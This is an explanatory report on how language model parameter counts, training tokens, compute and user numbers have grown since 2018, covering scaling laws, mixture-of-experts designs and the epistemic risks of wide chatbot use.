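# Growth in AI model size, training data and number of users, and where it is heading

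## What is being counted, and why does it matter for what people believe?

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and continues it, one small piece at a time. How it does this depends on a very large set of numbers, not on rules that someone wrote. The numbers start out more or less random, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts real text well. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on these models. Since the late 2010s, the models have become larger, they train on more text, and far more people use them.

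People now ask chatbots questions they would once have asked a search engine, a book or a colleague. The growth of these systems therefore affects what many people believe, though the direction of the effect is not obvious. Working it out requires separate measures of model size, training data and number of users, because the three have grown at different rates since 2023 and "bigger" can refer to any of them.

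### Parameters, tokens and users

A model's size is the number of its parameters, or weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. Counting conventions differ a little. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) left out the parameters that turn pieces of text into numbers, because size predicted performance more cleanly without them. The difference hardly matters in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

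The gap between total and active parameters is much larger. In a conventional "dense" model, every parameter helps process every piece of text. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, and a routing step picks only a few of them each time. Its total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are the ones it uses for any one piece of text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones, about 3% (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the design is attractive because a model can store more information without more computation.

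The pieces of text are tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Kaplan and colleagues' tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about ten tokens for every seven words. Another tokenizer would split the same text differently, so comparisons of token counts between models are slightly inexact.

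A model's training corpus is the text and other data it trains on, and its size is also measured in tokens. The size of the corpus can differ from the number of tokens processed in training. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Brown and colleagues introduced, trained on 300 billion tokens, but its training covered only 40% of the filtered web documents available. Other models train on parts of their corpus several times. Estimates of the computation needed for training should use the number of tokens processed, including repeats.

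Outsiders can check the size of an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses this definition and adds that an open-weight model need not be open source. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which also requires the tokenizer, a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model. It defines a closed model as a system that accepts text through an interface, applies a hidden procedure and returns text. That procedure may involve several models, so a closed product may not have a single size.

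The usual measure of how many people use AI is weekly active users, the accounts or people that a company counts as having used its product at least once in a week. Someone who asks one question counts the same as someone who works with the product all day. A person who uses two rival products counts twice in any sum of the companies' figures. Surveys of the field therefore tend to give minimum figures. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives "at least 700 million" weekly users of leading systems.

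### The cost of training and of use

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or one multiplication. A simple rule gives a good estimate:

**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

Kaplan and colleagues explain where the six comes from. To process one token, a model multiplies each active parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Training must also work out how to change each parameter so that the next prediction is better. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, or four more per parameter.

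For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the rule gives

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

The table in Brown and colleagues has 3.14 × 10^23, because they started from the unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, it gives

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

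Counting only active parameters is standard for mixture-of-experts models. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does this for a model with 400 billion total and 13 billion active parameters. Putting DeepSeek's total of 1.6 trillion parameters into the formula instead would overstate the compute by a factor of about 33.

Whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro is "bigger" than GPT-3 depends on what is counted. It has nine times as many total parameters but less than a third as many active ones. It was trained on 110 times as much text, using about 31 times as much compute.

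The rule ignores attention, the operation by which a model relates the tokens of a passage to one another. Brown and colleagues estimated that attention typically took under 10% of the total computation for the models they examined, but GPT-3 handled passages of only 2,048 tokens. The computation needed for ordinary attention rises with the square of the passage's length. DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepts a million tokens, so DeepSeek-AI built a form of attention that needs less computation. The 33 trillion tokens cover only pre-training, the long first stage. DeepSeek then trained the model further on selected examples and by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and is trained towards those that score well. The figure of 9.7 × 10^24 is therefore somewhat low.

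Running a trained model to answer users is called inference. It needs no backward pass, so the compute it takes is about 2 × active parameters × tokens processed. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), a paper on automated content review, uses this formula to compare models. The number of active parameters can vary within a single model. DeepSeek's later V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes.

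The two formulas together imply that a model uses more compute for inference than for training once it has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that is about 99 trillion tokens. A hypothetical service with 100 million daily users, each accounting for 10,000 tokens a day, would reach that total in about 100 days.

### How to read a growth rate

Writers on AI express the same growth rate in three ways. If a quantity multiplies by *g* every year, then

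doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log *g*

orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀ *g*

where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Take *g* = 5, the yearly growth in the training compute of leading language models since 2020 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The doubling time is 12 × 0.301 ÷ 0.699, or 5.2 months, and the quantity gains 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over five years |
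|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 0.30 | 32× |
| 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 | 98× |
| 4× | 6 months | 0.60 | 1,024× |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 3,125× |
| 6× | 4.6 months | 0.78 | 7,776× |

The last column shows why long projections need care. Epoch AI estimates growth of 5× a year, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Over five years, the upper rate yields more than seven times as much growth as the lower one.

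### Where the figures come from

Many published charts of AI growth are based on the public database of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021. The database covers over 3,700 models, the earliest from 1950, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* overview of November 2026. Stanford's AI Index and the website Our World in Data both draw on the database.

To enter the database, a model must be reliably documented, learn from data and have actually been trained. Staff then mark some models as notable. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page lists the grounds for this, including a state-of-the-art result, more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, historical significance and a training cost above a million dollars. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and sparse before 2010. Prominent releases are usually added within days, but less prominent ones sometimes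 take months.

This collection is curated, so its trend lines describe prominent models, not AI models in general. Epoch AI's *Records* defines a "frontier" model as one of the top five by training compute at its release, while Epoch AI's *AI models* uses the top ten. A trend for "frontier models" can therefore shift a little with the definition.

The larger difficulty is missing data. Of the 3,731 models counted on the *Records* page, 64% have a parameter count and only 38% have a figure for training compute. When a developer publishes no compute figure, Epoch AI's staff estimate one using the methods described on its *Estimation* page. They prefer to count operations with the rule of six. If they can't, they multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed that real training runs achieve, typically 30% to 50%.

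We can check the two methods against each other. For Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the hardware method gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP and the count of operations gives 8.4 × 10^23. The estimates agree to within 10%, which is reassuring, but Meta had published nearly all the information required for either calculation.

When a developer does not disclose how much compute a model used, Epoch AI may have to estimate it by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. These estimates cannot be used as evidence that compute improves test scores, because they already assume that it does, and Epoch AI tells researchers to exclude them from any analysis of that question.

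Each entry has a confidence grade for its least certain figure. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31, each with 90% probability. The estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is based on second-hand reports and is graded "Speculative". At 5× a year, it takes more than two years to grow by a factor of 31. A trend through many such points can still be sound if the errors are not all in the same direction, but a comparison between two of them may mean very little.

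Developers have become less open about their models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but the report says this probably understates the real growth, because the companies most likely to have larger models have stopped reporting.

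The same pattern appears in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores developers on what they make public. In its 2025 edition, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, a category that includes size. Developers of open-weight models scored higher overall, though some were still quite opaque. Announcing the results, Stanford (2025) described the whole industry as opaque about training data, training compute, how people use the models and how that use affects society. Evidence is therefore missing on what people believe as well as on model size.

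### Epistemic risk

Epistemic risk is the risk that people come to hold false, unfounded or needlessly uniform beliefs, or lose the means to check them. The definition includes unfounded beliefs because a person can be right by luck, for example by believing an answer only because it is fluent. Beliefs are needlessly uniform when the evidence is consistent with several views but nearly everyone comes to hold the same one.

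Bengio and colleagues classify manipulation as a form of malicious use, unreliable output as a malfunction, and the loss of human autonomy as a systemic risk. These dangers have different causes, but epistemic risk spans all three, since a person can end up with the same false belief whether a propagandist planned it or a chatbot made an error.

Growth could affect this risk by changing how often answers are wrong, how convincing they are, how many people receive them, and how similar the errors are. Multiplying the first three gives the number of people misled. Suppose 10 million people ask a chatbot a question, 10% get a wrong answer, and half of those believe it. Then 500,000 people are misled. Now suppose a better model halves the error rate to 5%, the number of users triples to 30 million, and half of those who get a wrong answer still believe it. Then 750,000 people are misled, even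 though each user is less likely to get a wrong answer.

That second world is not necessarily worse, because 28.5 million people in it received a correct answer, and some of them would otherwise have believed something false. The effect on people's beliefs depends on what they would have consulted instead, which might have been an encyclopedia or a rumour. A persuasive system can lead people to accept false answers, but it also leads them to accept true ones they would otherwise have doubted.

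The multiplication leaves out how similar people's errors are, which can matter just as much. Two groups could answer 100 questions with the same 5% error rate. If the people in one group use sources that err independently, about one person in twenty is wrong on each question, and a conversation with a neighbour will often expose the mistake. If everyone in the other group relies on one model that always gives the same answers, they are all wrong on the same five questions, and a neighbour will only confirm the mistake.

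Whether growth raises epistemic risk is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ between the four quantities. A larger model might make fewer errors, but the remaining ones might be harder to spot. How similar the errors are depends partly on how many different models people consult, which counts of parameters, tokens or users don't measure.

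## How do developers choose between a bigger model and more text?

Developers usually know how much compute they can use before the model exists, because it depends on how many chips are available and for how long. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so the same compute can train a model with twice the parameters on half the text. To choose the balance between model size and text, researchers use scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how good a larger model will be from the results of many smaller training runs.

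### The loss formula

"Good" here means a low loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. At a loss of 2, that probability is typically e^−2, or about 14%. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, trained 47 models and found that those with a lower loss also scored higher on a broad set of tests of knowledge and reasoning. But loss measures how well a model predicts text, whether the text is true or false, so a model that has learned how a popular myth usually continues gets a lower loss on text that repeats it.

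Kaplan and colleagues published the first influential laws for language models in 2020. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and each doubling in size lowered the loss by about 5%, as long as text and compute were plentiful. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and put size and text into one formula:

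**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no one can be certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the penalty for the model's finite size, and the third is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Because the exponents are so small, returns diminish quickly. Doubling the model's size removes only about 21% of the size penalty, and doubling the text removes about 18% of the text penalty.

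### Two conflicting recommendations

The two groups disagreed about how to use more compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the amount of text as compute to the power 0.27, so a developer with a thousand times the compute should build a model about 155 times as large and train it on only 6.5 times as much text. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents close to 0.5 for both, so the same developer should multiply each by about 32. In practice, their rule works out to about 20 tokens per parameter.

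The largest models of 2020 and 2021 followed the earlier advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, yet each trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. By the later rule, GPT-3 should have been trained on more than ten times as much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it gradually over a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) instead traced most of the gap to the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out of their counts. These parameters are a negligible part of a huge model but make up half the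 total in a model with about 10 million others. When Pearce and Song trained five tiny models, they got an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 with these left out.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the Kaplan result and then removed its three causes one by one: the uncounted computation in the model's last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and optimizer settings that did not suit every model size. With these corrected, their results agreed closely with those of Hoffmann and colleagues, and the learning-rate schedule was not essential. Both papers therefore support Hoffmann and colleagues' advice but contradict their explanation of the Kaplan error.

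The later paper had an error of its own. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best split in three ways, and the third, which used the formula above, did not quite fit with the other two. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

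The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the paper's lead authors later confirmed, and rounding in the printed constants added to the error. The old constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, in line with the other two methods. The correction did not change the practical advice. It also showed that the data only loosely constrain the formula, since the standard error on the constant 2,085 is about 1,300. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts behind the original fit were also ambiguous by up to 15%, but the ratio stayed near 20 whichever counts they used.

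### Gopher against Chinchilla

DeepMind tested its rule by training a new model, Chinchilla, on about the same budget as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times the text. The corrected formula predicts the following:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
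| Size penalty | 0.050 | 0.082 |
| Text penalty | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Chinchilla has a slightly larger size penalty than Gopher but a much smaller text penalty. In the formula, shifting 1% between model size and text changes each penalty by a percentage proportional to its exponent, so the budget is best split when α times the size penalty equals β times the text penalty. For Gopher these products are 0.018 and 0.048, so it was far too large for the amount of text it was trained on. For Chinchilla both are 0.028.

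A difference of 0.03 in loss is about a seventh of the avoidable part. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, and it did better in 51 of the subjects. Only part of that gain came from the split, because Chinchilla also had a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues also ran a cleaner but much smaller test, using 10^21 FLOP to train each of two models. One had 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size they recommended, and the other had 4.7 billion, close to Kaplan's recommendation. The smaller model ended with the lower loss.

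### The cost of serving users

Compute-optimal training gives the lowest loss for a given training budget. A company with users has a second bill to pay. If users' requests come to T tokens over the model's life, the total cost is

**6ND + 2NT = 2N × (3D + T)**

For Chinchilla, serving users takes as much compute as training did once the model has served 4.2 trillion tokens, three times its training text. A large user base changes the best design because extra training text adds compute only once, while extra parameters add compute during training and again with every token served. The more tokens users will need, the stronger the case for training a smaller model for longer. This is called overtraining, which means training past the point where a larger model would have reached the same training loss with less compute. The term is slightly misleading, because the extra text still improves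 the model.

Suppose a developer wants a model exactly as good as Chinchilla. The corrected formula gives the amount of text that a model of half or a quarter the size would need to reach the same loss, and the cost formula then gives the lifetime bill, here in units of 10^24 FLOP:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training only | Plus 1 trillion tokens served | Plus 10 trillion | Plus 100 trillion |
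|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | **0.59** | **0.73** | 2.0 | 14.6 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 0.77 | 0.84 | **1.5** | 7.8 |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 | **6.6** |

For the hypothetical service with 100 million daily users described earlier, the last three columns correspond to one day, ten days and a little over three months. A laboratory that trains a model only to study it should choose the largest of the three, while a company with 100 million users should choose the smallest, even though it costs five times as much to train.

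Sardana and colleagues did this calculation for a range of cases. A developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens saves 17% of total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens served, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28%. These percentages are approximate because they used the uncorrected constants, but the direction of the effect follows from just the formula for total compute.

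Sardana and colleagues trained a small model, with 150 million parameters, on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that its loss kept falling throughout, though more slowly than formulas fitted to shorter runs predict. The 17.5-billion-parameter model in the table, at nearly 1,700 tokens per parameter, would therefore probably need even more text than the table gives. According to the formula, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never match Chinchilla, however much text it was trained on, because its size penalty alone would be too great.

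Developers have moved a long way in this direction. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion, so training compute rose 7.5 times while model size stayed the same. Google trained Gemma-7B on about 860 tokens per parameter. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, lists the jump in demand after ChatGPT as the first reason leading models shrank in 2023 and 2024. The calculation requires developers to guess demand before training begins, and Erdil thinks this jump exceeded what providers expected.

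### Storing more than is used

In a dense model, the number of parameters, N, determines both how much the model can store and how much compute it uses per token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the total number of parameters determines how much the model can store, while the number of active parameters (those used for each token) determines the compute per token in both training and serving.

In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group trained over 300 models to compare how much compute dense and mixture-of-experts models need to reach the same loss. Their mixture-of-experts test model had 17.5 billion total parameters but only 0.85 billion active ones. It slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters after both were trained on the same trillion tokens. It needed about a seventh of the compute to train, and needs about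 a seventh as much per token to run. The hardware must hold nearly three times as many parameters in memory, but a single copy can serve many users at once.

Earlier researchers had found that this advantage fades as models grow. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that this happened because every model had been trained on the same amount of text. Tian and colleagues found instead that the advantage grows with the computing budget. Tian and colleagues also found that the best mixture-of-experts model trains on more text than the best dense one. Their fitted formulas imply that, at 10^22 FLOP, it uses a little over half as much computation per token and trains on about 1.8 times as much text.

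The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models because it could refer to total or active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 21 tokens per total parameter, which looks close to compute-optimal, but about 670 per active parameter, which looks heavily overtrained. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) reports that total parameters alone account for 93% of the variation in performance between models, and active parameters alone for 64%. Total size is therefore a better guide to quality than active size, although it is a poor guide to cost.

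Researchers disagree about how few experts a model should use at a time. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports that at each of five training budgets, using a smaller share of the parameters lowered the best achievable loss. The best model then had more total parameters and fewer active ones. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), based on models with up to 9 billion total parameters, puts the optimum at around seven active experts. The studies may disagree partly because they hold different things fixed. Activating more experts generally helps at a fixed total size, but at a fixed training budget the same compute might be more useful elsewhere. Counts of arithmetic also leave out the work of moving data between chips, so the design with the lowest loss per operation may not be the best on a real cluster.

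### Distillation and long reasoning

Another way to get a good small model is to train a large one first and have the small one imitate it. In this method, called distillation, the small "student" model learns the probabilities that the large "teacher" model gives to all the possible next tokens. These carry more information than the single token that came next in the text, which is all a model learns from in ordinary training. In a looser form of distillation, the teacher writes text for the student to train on.

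In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple tested when distillation is worthwhile, using teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation beat ordinary training when the student's training budget was modest and the teacher either already existed or had other uses. If a developer must train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training is better. With enough text and compute, distillation's advantage disappears. A better teacher can also produce a worse student if its predictions are too hard for the student to imitate.

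These conditions suit a company with many users and several products. It can train one very large model, distil it into several small ones and serve mostly those. Erdil thought OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably made this way. The size of the model a company offers the public may therefore be a poor guide to the size of the largest model it has trained.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, raise the cost of serving even without new users. If a model writes ten hidden tokens for each one it shows, its output is eleven times as long, which shifts the calculation above further towards small models. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler way to use compute on an answer, which is to let the model try several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the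 chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A large model with *p* = 0.3 and one attempt succeeds 30% of the time. For the same money, a model a tenth of the size with *p* = 0.1 can make ten attempts, and at least one succeeds 65% of the time.

In their experiments, small overtrained models performed best on all eight tasks when training and inference budgets were equal. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters succeeded 49.9% of the time with about 27 attempts, while a compute-optimal model with 455 million parameters succeeded 27.3% of the time with about two. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the result may not hold for leading systems. The measure also counts a success if any attempt is right, even if no one can tell which. A computer can often check a program or a proof automatically, but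 getting 27 different answers to a factual question is not much help. Erdil adds that small models may become less coherent over long stretches of reasoning, so that larger ones gain more as the inference budget rises.

### When text is the limit

Everything so far assumes that a developer can always get more text. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to training runs that ended before one full pass through the corpus, so it treats each token as new. Overtraining uses up text quickly, as with the 29 trillion tokens in the table, and developers may have to train on the same text more than once.

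Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that the formula fits runs with repeated text poorly because it adds the size and text penalties separately, although the two interact in such runs. A formula that links them fitted much better. An earlier paper, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), identifies a similar fault in laws designed for repeated text, which overlook overfitting. After too many passes, a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

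Both papers test regularization, meaning changes to training that discourage memorising. Xu and colleagues hid random parts of the input during training, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times the unique text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* also reports gains from combining several models and from training a model on its own output. If such methods limit overfitting, a developer with spare compute and no new text can reduce only the penalty for limited model size. A shortage of text would therefore push developers towards larger models, while a growing user base pushes them towards models that are cheap to run. A mixture-of-experts model can partly meet both needs by adding total parameters while keeping the number of active ones low.

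## How has the size of the largest models changed since 2018?

GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, had 117 million parameters. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, about 24,000 times as many. Model sizes rose extremely fast until 2020 and more slowly until 2023. The models behind the leading products then shrank, and since 2025 the largest open-weight models have been growing again. However, Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, fewer than GPT-3 used in 2020.

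| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million | 117 million | 100% |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 100% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 530 billion | 530 billion | 100% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 1.8 trillion (outside estimate) | undisclosed | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 100% |
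| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

### From GPT-1 to GPT-4

GPT-3 had roughly 1,500 times as many parameters as GPT-1. Erdil counts about two years between the two models, which makes the growth 39× a year. GPT-4 followed two years and nine months later. At an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters, it was about ten times as large as GPT-3, so growth had slowed to 2.3× a year.

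OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so the growth rate after GPT-3 could be well off. The slowdown is much more certain. Epoch AI's confidence grades also apply to parameter counts, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, and a "Speculative" figure can be off by a factor of 31. Even if GPT-4 had been 31 times as large as estimated, growth after GPT-3 would still have been only about 8× a year.

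### The leading products shrink

In December 2024, Erdil estimated in Epoch AI's newsletter that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. The largest models would have had about 8 trillion by then if model size had kept growing at the pace set between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

Neither company had disclosed these sizes, so Erdil estimated them from prices and speeds. The original GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 and produced at most about 55 tokens a second for each user, while GPT-4o cost $10 and produced 100 to 150. Better chips or thinner profit margins might explain some of these changes, so Erdil also modelled the cost of running GPT-4 on the H200, a newer Nvidia chip. Even on that chip, a comfortable speed above 100 tokens a second required a much smaller model, probably about an eighth of GPT-4's size.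 Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower than GPT-4o and cost $15, which suggested that it was larger.

Erdil acknowledged that the estimate for GPT-4o could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but even at 400 billion parameters, GPT-4o would be less than a quarter of GPT-4's estimated size. The sizes of open-weight models are certain, and two released by late 2024, Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 70B, scored better than the original GPT-4 on a combined index of benchmarks with less than a tenth of its estimated parameters.

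The models that companies sold to the public shrank, but the largest models they trained may not have. Meta's biggest open-weight model grew from 70 billion parameters in 2023 to 405 billion in 2024.

Erdil attributed the shrinking to the surge in users, distillation, the correction of the Kaplan scaling law, long hidden reasoning and synthetic data, meaning training text that a model has written. Producing such text takes compute, so a developer can put more compute into each training token without adding parameters. Erdil expected models to stop shrinking because some of these causes could not last. Developers could correct the Kaplan error only once, and demand was unlikely to grow again as suddenly as it had after ChatGPT.

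### Open-weight models pass a trillion

In July 2025 Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, with just over a trillion parameters. Its architecture closely follows that of DeepSeek-V3, but it has 54% more total parameters and about an eighth fewer active ones.

In *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's researchers report training a series of small mixture-of-experts models that each used eight experts per token and differed only in their total number of experts. More experts consistently gave a lower loss for the same compute. To reach a loss of 1.5, a model with 384 experts needed 1.69 times less compute than one with 64, and 1.15 times less than one with 256. The gains were shrinking, and models that use a very small share of their experts are harder to run, so the researchers chose 384 experts for Kimi K2, with eight used per token.

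DeepSeek went to 1.6 trillion parameters with V4-Pro in April 2026, and Moonshot AI to 2.8 trillion with Kimi K3 three months later. The growth rates differ a great deal with the pair of models and the type of parameter:

| From | To | Years | Growth in total parameters per year | Growth in active parameters per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | GPT-3 | 2.0 | 39× | 39× |
| GPT-3 | GPT-4 | 2.75 | 2.3× | unknown |
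| DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K3 | 1.6 | 2.5× | 1.9× |
| Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 | 1.0 | 2.7× | 3.2× |
| GPT-3 | Kimi K3 | 6.2 | 1.6× | 0.92× |

Since GPT-3, total parameters have risen sixteenfold, while active parameters have fallen by about 40%. From Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, however, active parameters grew faster than total parameters, even though K3 uses a smaller share of its experts for each token. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts per token, or 1.8%, while K2 uses 2.1%. The extra active parameters are in the parts that every token passes through, such as attention. The published totals imply that these parts have about 55 billion parameters in K3 and about 11 billion in K2. K3 also has 93 layers, compared with 61 in K2.

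Extra stored parameters seem to help most with remembering facts. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro alongside a smaller model, V4-Flash, which has 284 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones. Before any further training, V4-Pro scored 55.2% on a set of short factual questions and V4-Flash scored 30.1%. Their scores were much closer on MMLU, a set of exam questions, at 90.1% for V4-Pro and 88.7% for V4-Flash. Factors other than size also affect factual recall, since the older DeepSeek-V3.2, with 671 billion parameters, scored 28.3% on the factual questions, slightly below V4-Flash.

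A bigger model doesn't necessarily cost its users more. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives a price of $15 per million output tokens, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and a quarter of the original GPT-4's price. Kimi K3 is about seven times as large as Erdil's estimate for Sonnet and over one and a half times as large as the estimate for GPT-4.

### Anything larger than Kimi K3?

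By the end of November 2026, no open-weight model had exceeded Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters. Shortly after K3, Alibaba announced Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion, as reported in Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). In October, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls the largest open-source model in the world. It is the same size as K3, according to its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, although some coverage describes it as a "3-trillion-class" model. 刘 (2026) reported for China News Service, in *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新*, that it is K3 with much more post-training.

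Among closed models, the largest stated sizes come from Elon Musk. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, traces his statements. In November 2025 Musk said that Grok 5, the next model from his company xAI, would have 6 trillion parameters, double the base model of Grok 3 and Grok 4. That would give those two about 3 trillion each, slightly more than Kimi K3. In April 2026 he said that xAI was training models of 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, but not which would become Grok 5. By early December xAI had released neither as Grok 5.

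xAI's products have not simply grown, either. In June 2026 the company finished training Grok V9-Medium, with 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times as many as the model it was then offering, according to Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026). The model on offer must have had about 500 billion. If all these figures count the same thing, xAI replaced a model of 3 trillion parameters with one a sixth of the size before it began to grow again, much as Erdil thought OpenAI had done two years earlier.

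### Has growth been only 5% a year?

By contrast, the technology research firm Omdia found in spring 2026 that the parameter counts of frontier models had grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021 (Electronic Specifier, *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up*). Omdia's analyst Alexander Harrowell links much of the slowdown to agents, models that carry out tasks using other software. Agents can leave part of the work to ordinary processors, which are cheaper than the specialised chips that run the model itself.

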